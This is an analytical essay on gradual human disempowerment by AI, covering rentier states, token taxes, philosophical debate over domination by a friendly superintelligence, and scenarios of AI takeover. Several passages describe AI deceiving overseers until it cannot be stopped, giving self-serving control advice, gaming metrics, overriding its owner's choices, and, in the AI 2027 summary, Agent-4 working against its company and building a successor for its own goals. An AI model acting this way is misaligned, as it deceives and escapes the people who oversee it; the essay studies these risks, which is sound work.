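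This could happen even if every machine does what its user asks. A company may use AI to raise profits, a ministry to cut costs, and a broadcaster to hold viewers' attention, but nobody has chosen the combined result. Changing course may also be expensive for leaders. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* describes a hypothetical company board that goes against its AI's advice and sees the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy.

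The argument depends heavily on the word "partly" in the first premise. If elections and courts are enough to make governments serve people, governments will keep doing so after they stop needing people's work.

### How a loss in one system could spread

The third premise describes feedback loops between the economy, the state and culture.

Companies can spend money to influence a government, which can then protect their income. Many European countries introduced taxes on digital services, which fell largely on American companies. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, recount that the United States threatened tariffs against any country that refused to drop its tax. When such a threat works, the companies keep money they can spend on the next dispute, and voters lose a tax that their parliament passed.

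A government that controls what AI tells people can make it harder for them to organise, which leaves the government freer to tighten its control. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) cites reports that some Chinese models refuse politically sensitive questions, in line with Chinese rules on AI. Culture can also influence the state. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman imagines an AI that shapes public opinion, drafts a citizens' initiative for the mass deportation of undocumented migrants, and organises the collection of signatures within days. The signatures would all be real, but the AI would have done much of the persuading.

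Culture and the economy could affect each other through care work. Jedlička describes an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues in which children formed strong bonds with robots within days and turned to them for comfort while their mothers were away, even though the robots could not speak. A family that trusts such a robot may hire a childminder less often. More children would then grow up with robots and find it normal to prefer them. The experiment is evidence only that children bond with robots, and Jedlička notes that there is no conclusive evidence yet that machines replace people in such relationships in the long term.

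These loops could all run in people's favour too. Voters who control the state can tax AI companies and limit what chatbots say to children, which protects their influence over the economy and culture. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harmful direction to prevail because companies profit from replacing people and would use their growing income to persuade governments and the public to allow more of it. This is plausible, but nobody has measured which pressure is stronger.

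### Whether AI income would work like oil income

The closest thing to a test is the experience of *rentier states*, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxes on their people's work. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. Oil weakens the first reason. A government that lives on oil gains little from good schools because it hardly needs the taxes graduates would pay. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, since oil runs out and still takes some workers to extract.

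One proposal is to track where governments get their money. In the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided an average of 11.5% of government revenue in 2022. Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

Research on oil supports part of the comparison. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, reviews a large literature and finds strong evidence that oil helps authoritarian governments survive. Between 1960 and 2008, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico successfully became a democracy. A combined analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies also found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy.

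The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo dispute this, concluding from data going back to 1800 that there was no such curse. Andersen and Ross reanalysed their data in *The big oil change* (2014) and found that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but that there has been a pronounced curse since about 1980. They attribute this change to governments in developing countries gaining control in the 1970s of oil income that had mostly gone to foreign companies. This explanation fits the rentier argument, because oil can free a government from depending on taxpayers only if the government gets the money. Ross, however, is a party to the dispute as well as its reviewer.

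Sceptics also suspect that bad government leads to more oil production, which would make oil appear to cause bad government even if it did not. Ross replies that investors avoid badly governed countries, so those countries explore less and extract their oil more slowly. This would make any harm oil does to government look smaller than it is.

The evidence is much weaker for existing democracies. Some studies find that oil makes them more stable, some find no such effect, and a few find that the effect depends on the country's wealth and the strength of its institutions. This matters because the argument about AI is largely about whether rich democracies would decay. The best evidence from oil is about dictatorships that last, so it applies more directly to a country like China.

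Researchers also still disagree considerably about how the resource curse works, according to Ross (2018) in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*. If oil keeps dictators in power mainly by paying for their police, rather than by freeing them from relying on taxpayers, the curse is weaker evidence of what would happen if a democracy no longer needed its people's work.

### Why oil states differ

Drago and Laine cite Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog's comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two oil states with long-ruling autocrats. Each earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Oman's figures suggest that most of its citizens do not live in abject poverty, contrary to what Irwin and colleagues write about rentier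 states such as Oman.

Eibl and Hertog explain such differences by the threats that rulers face. Oman's sultan took power in 1970 during a rebellion in the south of the country, so he had good reason to win people's loyalty with clinics and schools. In such cases, people's ability to cause trouble gives rulers a reason to serve them, as the need for taxes does elsewhere. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of unrest would work against a government with advanced AI, which could spot a plot early and use cheap autonomous drones against rebels.

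Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. Before it found oil, it already had a stable democracy, working courts, a competent civil service with little corruption, and a press that watched the government. It invests its oil income in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Rich democracies are in a similar position with AI because they already have such institutions. But Norway's government still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, including taxes on wages and spending. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a huge windfall while it still needs its people, which is easier than serving people it does not need.

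Governments do not always serve people whose work they need. Foreigners make up more than nine tenths of Qatar's workforce, yet they cannot vote there. Qatari citizens receive generous benefits, though the state needs their work far less. Emerson's theory explains this fairly well, because the state can easily replace any one foreign worker even though it could not manage without them as a group.

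### Armies, taxes and the vote

A historical version of the first premise also holds that rulers gave people the vote because they needed their taxes and military service. Britain fits this well. Millions of men had served in the First World War, many without the right to vote, and in 1918 Parliament gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 and to many women over 30. In the United States, campaigners argued that people old enough to fight in Vietnam were old enough to vote, and the voting age fell to 18 in 1971.

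Governments' need for soldiers and taxes does not explain other cases well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war. India adopted universal suffrage soon after independence, although it had no conscription and most Indians were too poor to pay income tax. The Soviet Union conscripted millions of men and never gave them a free choice of government. Black Americans paid taxes and fought in both world wars, but southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. A government's need for people seems to strengthen those who are already demanding the vote, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for winning it.

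Keeping the vote may also be easier than winning it. Britain, the United States and France ended conscription between 1960 and 2001, and none of them took the vote from anyone as a result. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of retired people whose work they do not need, and politicians who try to cut those pensions tend to lose votes. These are good reasons to doubt that governments would abandon people as soon as machines replaced them. But no democracy has ever existed in which hardly anyone's work was needed. All of these countries still needed most adults to work, and workers have reason to support pensions because they expect to grow old.

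### When a few people gain what others lose

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that governments may lose interest in citizens whose work they do not need, but expects the power most people lose to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials rather than to machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, governments can tax those wages at more than 50% and give people the money.

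Davidson also doubts that this small group would then lose control. Only dozens of people run the leading states and AI companies. If developers can make AI do what they want, those people could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading, and would be few enough to agree on limits. Davidson guesses that in such a world, everybody losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. Davidson calls the notes containing this estimate very rough, so the ranking matters more than the number.

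Holding the highest office does not guarantee power, though. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but the king no longer decides how to spend them. A president could end up in a similar position if the government's AI systems served the institutions of the state rather than the president. The comparison is imperfect because Charles I and James II fought to keep their power, and Parliament's supporters had to execute Charles and later drive out James. Davidson's small group would probably fight for its power too, and it would have better advisers than the kings had.

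A small group could also seize power deliberately. Plotters have always needed soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent troops into Moscow, but elite units refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Machines built to obey one leader would carry out such an order. Davidson and two colleagues at Forethought describe three ways to gain such a force. A head of state or of a company could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that others later use, or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves.

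The two routes call for different defences. Drago and Laine describe a slow change without any plot, during which people would still have elections and courts. A coup could remove both in days. Developers could reduce the risk of a coup by training AI to refuse unlawful orders, but that training would not stop an elected government from lawfully neglecting people it did not need.

### Votes, property and personal AI

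Citizens have a lot of political power today, and they could use it before they lose it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* points out that the US government could tax or expropriate AI laboratories, forbid automation, or shut AI down. Companies and moderate politicians want to avoid such measures, so they have a reason to offer people protection in advance. Davidson adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with AI's help. But people may see no reason to act until it is too late, which is also a problem with withholding chips or labour.

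Property would protect its owners only as long as the state enforced their rights to it, and owners without wages would depend more on that enforcement.

Aligned AI, which does what the person it serves wants, could also strengthen citizens. An assistant could read a proposed law, explain how the law would affect its owner, and help them object. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* accepts that this would help but argues that it would not be enough, because states and companies would have AI too. In its invented example, people now have 60% of the ability to shape events, and companies and states have 20% each. If AI made people twice as effective but made companies and states ten times as effective, people's share would fall to about 23%, even though each person could do more than before. People would keep their share if AI helped all three equally, so the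 outcome depends on who gets the best systems.

The loss of power is also a matter of degree. Bales argues in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI systems, and that the case for expecting such systems is speculative. People could lose much of their influence over governments even if AI never became that powerful.

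### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects more broadly that gradual scenarios treat technology as if it developed by its own logic while people looked on. The scenarios include feedback, but only the kind that makes matters worse. Jedlička analyses Kulveit and colleagues' argument and a scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which many smaller harms from AI add up until society collapses. He argues that both leave out several processes that have shaped earlier technologies.

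People who blame AI for layoffs may turn against it even if their employers had other reasons. Such opposition can become organised action. English textile workers, the Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, Hollywood writers went on strike and demanded limits on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI threatens many highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers were. He also expects an opposing bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and incomes depend on the AI industry.

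Politicians have begun to respond to these worries. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of how 33 parliaments deal with AI and work, cites a bill by Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a moratorium on AI data centres.

Institutions also shape the outcome. Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, and such choices are hard to undo once people have built around them. Early decisions about AI, such as whether companies publish their models' weights, may last as long. Institutions already differ around the world. The European Union has strong labour protections and strict AI laws, China's Communist Party keeps tight control of companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules. Jedlička therefore thinks people everywhere are unlikely to lose power in the same way, whereas Kulveit and colleagues suggest they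 would when they call the loss global.

His last process is psychological. Some people will become attached to AI companions and defend them. Others will feel that machines are limiting their freedom and will try to win it back, which psychologists call *reactance*. Either group could grow into a political movement.

Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point when people's expectations of very advanced AI become strong enough to change how it is developed, used or governed. This could happen before such AI exists. A widespread belief that machines will take over could then lead people to stop them in time, which would make the belief false.

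Resistance works largely because the other side needs the people who resist. The writers' strike won limits on AI because studios still needed writers. The Luddites had much less success. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against them and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and factory owners kept the machines. But the government still needed soldiers who would obey. If machines replaced both workers and soldiers, a strike would do employers little harm and a revolt might be hopeless. Kulveit and colleagues expect that security forces equipped with AI could contain a revolt. Some of the processes Jedlička describes could also speed up the loss of power, since AI-loyalists would defend further automation and early choices could make it hard to reverse.

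Jedlička concedes that governments might suppress a revolt and become stronger for it, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. He does not estimate how likely resistance is to succeed. His critique is strongest for the coming years, while employers and governments still need people, and a smooth, worldwide slide into powerlessness looks unlikely in that period. It gives much less reason for confidence about later years, so a great deal depends on whether people resist early.

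### Taxes on AI use

Governments could respond to falling wages by taxing AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on *tokens*, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, which AI companies already count for billing. A 10% tax would raise ten cents on every dollar's worth of tokens.

Governments may badly need the money. Irwin and colleagues cite a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of the economy's output that a government can collect in taxes on work:

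(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε (epsilon) measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If ε is 1, the government can collect up to 37.5% of output when workers receive 60% of income. When workers receive only 6%, as in the earlier example with nine machine workers per person, it can collect at most 5.7%. A government that wanted to spend a third of output would then need to raise more than four fifths of its revenue elsewhere.

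A token tax would be harder to avoid than a tax on AI companies' profits because it applies where the customer is. Companies can move profits to low-tax countries by transferring ownership of software and patents. Countries with no AI companies of their own could also collect a token tax. They might need to act together, though, because the United States could threaten tariffs, as it did over taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues think a regional coalition would be harder to intimidate than a single country.

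Collecting the tax would be difficult. An AI company could report fewer tokens than it sold, and outsiders cannot easily check, partly because models also produce hidden reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues suggest three checks, each used if the one before fails:

- Cloud companies, which run the models, compare the reported tokens with their own records.
- The government charges a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, much as Norway uses standard values to tax oil.
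- Auditors inspect how the model produced its output.

The first two do not yet work reliably, and AI companies would resist the third to protect their trade secrets. Businesses could also avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own chips.

Another weakness of the design is that it might raise money from consumers while doing little to remove companies' incentive to replace workers, which is one of the main reasons for such taxes. To avoid discouraging investment, Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption and exempt AI that businesses use to produce other things. A company that replaced its accountants with AI would therefore pay no tax on that AI. The revenue would also be less stable than Irwin and colleagues hope. They argue that a token tax, unlike a tax on computation, would stay the same if a model became twice as efficient. That is true of a fixed charge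 per token, but they propose a percentage of the price, so the tax on each token would fall if the company passed on its savings.

A token tax could protect citizens, or it could make the state more dependent on machines. According to Andersen and Ross, oil became an obstacle to democracy when governments captured income that had gone to foreign companies. A token tax would also move income from companies to the government. If it provided 60% of government revenue, a 10% fall in taxed spending on AI would reduce total revenue by 6%. The government would then have its own reason to oppose slowing AI down or requiring slower human review.

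Rejecting the tax would not avoid this problem. As wages shrank, the government would run short of money for courts, schools and pensions, and would have to bargain with the companies that had it. Citizens would be safer if the government used the tax to give them shares. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) discusses proposals of this kind, known as universal basic capital. Voters would have more power to demand such shares while their taxes still paid for most government spending.

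## Whether dependence on a well-meaning machine would be bad

Most of the dangers described so far come from machines that fail or from people who neglect or exploit others. Suppose instead that a superintelligence looks after people reliably because it cares about them. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said that people might never get control back from computers, and that "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets". The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak later said that people would want to be the family pet.

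Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that this would be disastrous even if the machine never hurt anyone. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, disagrees, but sets out Sparrow's argument in steps much like these:

1. People should want to be free.
2. Freedom requires that nothing dominate them.
3. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them.
4. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

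### The slave with a kind master

*Domination* means being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not they ever use it. *Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) restates the philosopher Philip Pettit's example of a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave goes anywhere and says anything, but the master could stop this at any moment, so the slave acts only with the master's permission. Pettit concludes that the slave is not free, because freedom requires "no doorkeeper who can close a door", however many doors are open.

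Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, gives the more ordinary example of an employer who could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. Interference here includes removing an option, penalizing it, deceiving someone about it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The power to interfere is clearly objectionable when it extends to people's *basic liberties*, the choices that matter for living well in a society and that everyone can enjoy at the same time, such as where to live and whom to meet.

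Sparrow compares people to pets for the same reason. A dog may roam the house freely, but only as long as its owner allows it. People under a superintelligence might try to please it, as dogs and cats please their owners, and find it hard to make plans without knowing how it would react. But Sparrow would object even if none of this happened, because people would still live as they liked only while the machine let them.

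### Whether unused power takes away freedom

Many people think of freedom as the absence of interference, a view associated with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. On that view, a slave with a kind master is free for as long as the kindness lasts. That is hard to accept, but Pettit's view has awkward results too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a gentle giant who could overpower all the neighbours but never would. Pettit's view implies that the giant makes them unfree, which hardly anyone would say.

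One solution is to count only actual or attempted interference as domination. But then a woman who avoids her husband's interference by constantly flattering him would not be dominated. A better solution is to count only power that someone could use without risking punishment. The giant then dominates nobody, because the police would step in. A superintelligence would still dominate people, because nobody could punish it, so the gentle giant is a weak objection to Sparrow.

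A stronger objection is that slavery is wrong in several ways, so it is hard to tell which one the example relies on. Imagining a kind master removes the cruelty, but the slave still has a lower status than the master. Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit's paper answers, thinks the main wrong is this inferiority. He thinks a natural person can be inferior in this way only to another natural person, so a machine could not put anyone in that position, although the people who controlled it could. Pettit replies that slaves would surely complain more about their master's power than about their rank.

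*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) defines domination differently, as using people for one's own ends. A machine that cared about people for their own sake would not dominate them in this sense. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke objects that the mere ability to interfere is too broad a test for domination. Gädeke looks instead for laws and customs that give some people a lower standing than others. A superintelligence might have great power without these, but people who relied on it to run their society would probably write such laws.

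Sparrow's second premise is therefore plausible but contested. Pettit's example supports it only if the master's power would still be objectionable without the slave's low status.

### A machine that cannot act against people's interests

Some philosophers doubt that a machine could dominate anyone. Hamilton reports that Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram think algorithms have no will of their own, so rule by algorithm could leave people freer than rule by officials, but only if citizens have enough influence over whoever runs the algorithm. A simple program that calculates a tax bill has no will of its own, but an advanced AI could fit Pettit's definition of an agent as a system that reliably pursues a goal in varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances.

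The harder case is a machine whose will *cannot* turn against people. Sparrow accepts that such a machine would preserve human freedom, but doubts that anyone could build one. Sparrow also questions whether something with such fixed limits on its desires would be an agent. Luck answers the second point well by noting that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun but are still agents.

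Under Pettit's theory, a kind character is not enough of an inner limit, because the master in the example has one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pettit counts an inner limit only if it disables a person as a deep-seated neurosis might. Training a machine to care about people seems more like giving it a kind character. Even if training made harmful choices impossible for the machine, an engineer who could retrain it would have the power instead.

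It also matters who decides what people's interests are. Krook imagines a self-driving car that refuses to take its owner to a best friend's birthday party because the roads are wet. The car may be right about the danger, and it is acting in what it judges to be the owner's interests, but the owner has no say. A machine that could never act against what it judged to be people's interests could therefore still overrule them every day. That limit would remove the machine's arbitrary power only if people themselves decided what counted as their interests.

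### Luck's comparison with God

Luck tests Sparrow's argument by replacing the superintelligence with God. God would be benevolent, as the kind master is, but nobody could overthrow God or pass Pettit's informal test for the absence of domination, which is being able to look the other in the eye as an equal. Luck concludes that anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should also want God not to exist, which many people would find hard to accept.

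The comparison won't persuade people who are willing to accept that conclusion. It also addresses only the machine's power. The God that Luck describes is perfectly good by definition, whereas a company's machine would be good only if its engineers had made it so.

For those who do want God to exist, Luck suggests giving up the premise that people should want to be completely free. Luck imagines two futures in which people grow decadent on technology that a friendly superintelligence helped them create, then decide to attack every alien civilisation that has, or might soon have, its own superintelligence. In the first future, the machine cannot act against human interests, so people destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can, and it stops them. The second future is better, even though the machine dominates people in it.

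Luck therefore thinks people should want *optimal freedom*, the most freedom they can have under a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so. Parents are an example of such a power. Anca Gheaus, whom Luck cites, argues that children could not get proper care and intimacy if their parents had no power over them, and that parents should raise them in the least dominating way possible.

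The two futures show that power over people can be worth having when it protects others, but not that people should accept it for their own good. They may not even be a counterexample to Pettit, because destroying other civilisations is not a choice that everyone could enjoy at the same time, and so is not a basic liberty. A machine that could only prevent such attacks would not affect people's basic liberties, but any machine able to stop a whole civilisation could probably do much more.

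Luck is not confident that a superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler. Sparrow allows that there may be circumstances in which people should agree to become AI's pets. So neither thinks freedom must always come first. They disagree mainly about how much a kind ruler's power should worry people.

### If only welfare counts

On the *welfare view*, dependence matters only because of how it affects people's lives, so depending on a machine that made those lives longer and happier would be good. Krook cites insurance data in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. If these figures held everywhere, someone with this view would want people to give up driving unless they enjoyed it enough to justify the extra injuries. The same reasoning would apply to medicine, careers and government as machines got better at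 each.

On this view, freedom still matters, because people often enjoy making their own decisions and learn from them, and the anxious flattery that Sparrow describes would make them miserable. But the benefits of a sufficiently good machine could outweigh these disadvantages.

Krook rejects such trade-offs and holds that no reward can make up for the loss of autonomy. He points out that American slaveholders defended slavery by saying that their slaves were happy. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that slaves sang most when they were most unhappy. Douglass's answer is a good one, but it does not support Krook's view over the welfare view, which also condemns slavery if the slaves were unhappy.

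Krook's other example has the same problem. From 2008 to 2021, the singer Britney Spears lived under a court order that gave her father control over her money, work and daily schedule, supposedly for her own good. She told the court that she wanted her life back. Both views can object to this arrangement because it constantly interfered with her and made her unhappy.

We need a case with no ill effects to separate the two views. In such a case, two people make the same choices and enjoy their lives equally, but one of them, without ever finding out, is in the power of someone who could interfere at any time and never does. On the welfare view, their lives are equally good. Pettit would say the second person is less free, because domination does not require the victim to know about it. No experiment could settle this disagreement. But even someone who agrees with Pettit could accept the second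 life in exchange for, say, a cure for cancer. Krook's claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is much harder to defend, because it would require people to refuse the machine even if millions of them died as a result.

### Choosing, leaving, inheriting and voting

A master whom people chose freely has no less power over them afterward. Whether they can reverse the choice matters more than whether they made it freely. Hamilton mentions Pettit's example of an alcoholic who is grateful to a friend for locking up the drink. If the alcoholic can ask for the key back and get it, the friend's power is harmless. The original choice may also be less free than it looks. A company that would go bankrupt without a machine can hardly refuse it, just as a worker with no other way to earn a living can hardly refuse an employer.

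Being able to end one's dependence helps a great deal in ordinary cases, such as when a worker could easily find another job. But a superintelligence would still have power over people who stopped using it. It could take a farmer's land even if the farmer lived entirely without machines and did not depend on it. Sparrow's argument is therefore about the machine's power, and dependence is only one source of that power.

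Dependence would matter much more with a weaker machine, or with an owner who could harm people only by cutting off a service. Withholding help does not fit neatly into Pettit's definition of interference, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Tom O'Shea's argument that sick people can be at the mercy of someone who fails to help them. Users of a machine they could not replace would be in much the same position. Giving them a good alternative would remove most of the objection.

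Children born into dependence could not have agreed to it, and they would not outgrow a superintelligence as they outgrow their parents. Each generation could decide for itself as long as people could still manage without the machine, but if the dependence were permanent, the first generation would decide for all the others. Corey Katz argues that a theory like Pettit's has trouble describing wrongs done to people who do not exist yet. Such a theory can still describe the machine's power over them once they are born.

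A vote over what a superintelligence does would solve the problem only if voters could judge its work and make it obey them. Pettit thinks that a state does not dominate its citizens if they share control over it equally, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that a formal right to override a machine is not enough if people lack the practical capacity to use it. Legislators can see whether a central bank has kept inflation down, and can change its instructions if it has not. If voters could not do the same with a superintelligence, their vote would count only for as long as the machine complied with it. Even a vote that worked could leave a minority at the mercy of a majority that controlled the machine.

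### The danger that kindness fails

Pettit points out that someone in another's power has reason to worry about both the power itself and the chance that its holder will use it. The second worry leads to a separate objection to dependence, that the machine's benevolence may be false, or may fail or change.

Dependence on a well-meaning machine could be bad because the machine might not stay well-meaning. This matters even to someone who cares only about welfare and sees nothing wrong with a kind master. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% a year. Over a century, the chance of at least one failure is then about 63%. Even at 0.1% a year, it is about 10%. If people could not correct the machine or do without it, one failure might be enough to ruin them permanently. Refusing the machine would also have risks, such as diseases it could have cured, so people would have to compare the risks of each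 choice.

If people cannot verify that the machine is kind, the complaint about power stays the same, but the danger is greater. A record of good behavior would help less than it seems, because it would rule out only machines that hide their aims badly. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the machine is kind and a 10% chance that it is only pretending until nobody can stop it. Both kinds of machine would behave perfectly in the meantime, so after twenty good years the chance that it is kind would still be 90%.

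Judging the machine by its results is also difficult because people would need some measure of good results, such as health or income, and the machine might learn to raise the measure without improving what it is meant to track. Rost argues that a machine far more capable than its overseers may be the only one able to determine whether a measure still captures what people value. People would then have to rely on the machine to check whether they were judging it properly.

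### Asking the machine how to control it

I. J. Good's condition for a safe ultraintelligent machine, that it be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, has the same problem. A docile machine would give honest advice, but a machine trying to escape control would give advice that sounded just as good and left it a way out. If people cannot tell the two kinds of advice apart, they cannot use the advice to work out which machine they have. The reasoning is circular because they can rely on the advice only if they already know that the machine is docile, which is a large part of what they needed the advice to ensure.

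The advice could still be useful if people had an independent reason to trust the machine. It might help them control the machine's successors, for example, or notice if the machine's own aims began to change. They could also use a design that came with a computer-checked proof, if somebody could state exactly what "under control" means. But if only the machine could tell whether that definition was adequate, people would again have to trust the machine.

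Asking a weaker machine that people can still check is more promising, because its docility would not depend on the stronger machine's advice. But the weaker machine would need to understand the stronger one well enough to detect bad advice, which gets harder as the gap in ability between them grows.

The underlying difficulty, according to Rost, is that a superintelligence that accepts correction is accepting limits it could overcome. It might do so because it has the right values, but then people need to know that it has them. Engineers might instead build limits that no intelligence could get around, but nobody has shown how. Rost also allows that the machine might decide for itself that accepting correction was wise, because it would keep people's trust. People would benefit for as long as the machine continued to believe this.

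## Six trajectories and the conditions each one needs

People would come to depend on a machine they could neither correct nor replace only after a long series of events, most of which might not happen. There are at least six possible trajectories, depending on which conditions come true and in what order. They range from the mildest, in which people depend on AI as they depend on electricity, to the harshest, in which machines run the economy for purposes of their own. One trajectory can also lead to another, so a period in which people direct the machines could end in any of the others.

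Three publications cover most of these trajectories. Anthropic described three possible futures in its June 2026 report on AI that builds itself. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that includes the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month and then splits into two endings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did.

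### Progress levels off

In this trajectory, AI systems stop improving much within a few years. Companies spend the next decade or two fitting them into ordinary work. Prices fall, and offices, hospitals and schools give up their older methods. A long outage would then do great damage, but engineers can repair the systems, customers can choose among suppliers, and people still have jobs and make the decisions.

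One of Anthropic's three futures is a stall. More data and compute might not produce good research judgement, and progress would then have to wait for a new idea as important as the Transformer. Chips or electricity might also run short. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely, because every ability it can measure is still improving. It expects large changes even without further progress. In the first weeks of its Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software, faster than people could fix them.

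Narayanan and Kapoor expect a similarly slow change without assuming that progress stops. They treat inventing better AI, turning it into products, and spreading those products through the economy as separate processes. Factory owners gained little from electricity until they had rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers, nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station.

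Adoption is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed two thirds of cases. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which does not help a doctor who has not yet noticed the infection.

This argument is about adoption, so it could be right even if models improved extremely fast. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warns that people who accepted the view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them may not have understood it. By the same reasoning, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not refute the view.

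The argument is weakest for AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude took over most of the coding in little more than a year, and the change didn't require rebuilding factories. If AI research became fully automated, the resulting machines might also do much of the slow work of adapting other companies to AI.

As of December 2026, machine abilities show little sign of levelling off, given the rapid rise in Remote Labor Index scores and METR's findings at Anthropic. The evidence for slow adoption is stronger, since few humanoid robots do useful work and employment in the US occupations most exposed to AI has grown since 2022.

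### People direct while machines do most of the work

In this trajectory, AI takes over carrying out tasks, while people choose the goals and judge the results. Each person directs more and more work until checking it becomes the bottleneck, and organisations restructure around that. Anthropic thinks this is probably where things are heading, and expects companies of 100 people to do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. The same technology would let a government watch its whole population, or tailor propaganda to each citizen.

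Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend more and more of their working time controlling AI. They disagree with Anthropic mainly about how fast this will happen.

This arrangement can last only if people remain better than machines at choosing goals or judging results, or if laws keep people in charge. People also need enough skill to recognise bad work and enough time to look for it. The arrangement could therefore fail without any breakthrough, if reviewers began approving work they no longer understood. One Anthropic employee said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

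In *AI 2027*, this period lasts only a few months. In March 2027, OpenBrain fully automates programming but keeps its engineers to manage 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3. By June, most of the engineers can no longer contribute anything useful, though research would still slow by half if everyone left. By September, a new model is better at AI research than any person.

People still lead most of the research at Anthropic, so this course describes the company fairly well today, but there are signs that this may not last. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports preliminary results from P-Zero Research which suggest that Claude Opus 5 matches human experts at choosing promising research directions. P-Zero tested this only on tasks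 where someone could check the answer, which are probably the easiest for AI.

### Machines take over research and then the economy

The harshest trajectory starts with fully automated AI research. Progress speeds up, people hand over decisions because machines decide better and faster, and robots then do the physical work. In Anthropic's version, the supply of compute sets the pace, and people mostly try to verify what a growing "virtual lab" is doing. Rare faults in today's models could become more common as each model builds the next, until people lose control.

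*AI 2027* puts dates and numbers on the research stage:

| Date in the scenario | Speed of progress in algorithms, compared with no AI help | Role of OpenBrain's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 times | Supervise AI closely on short tasks |
| January 2027 | 3 times | Manage teams of AI agents |
| March 2027 | 4 times | Choose research directions, but write no code |
| June 2027 | 10 times | Only the best researchers still add anything |
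| September 2027 | 50 times | Can barely follow the work |

In the autumn, researchers find evidence that the newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. An oversight committee of officials and executives has to decide whether to stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because a Chinese rival is two months behind. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals rather than the company's.

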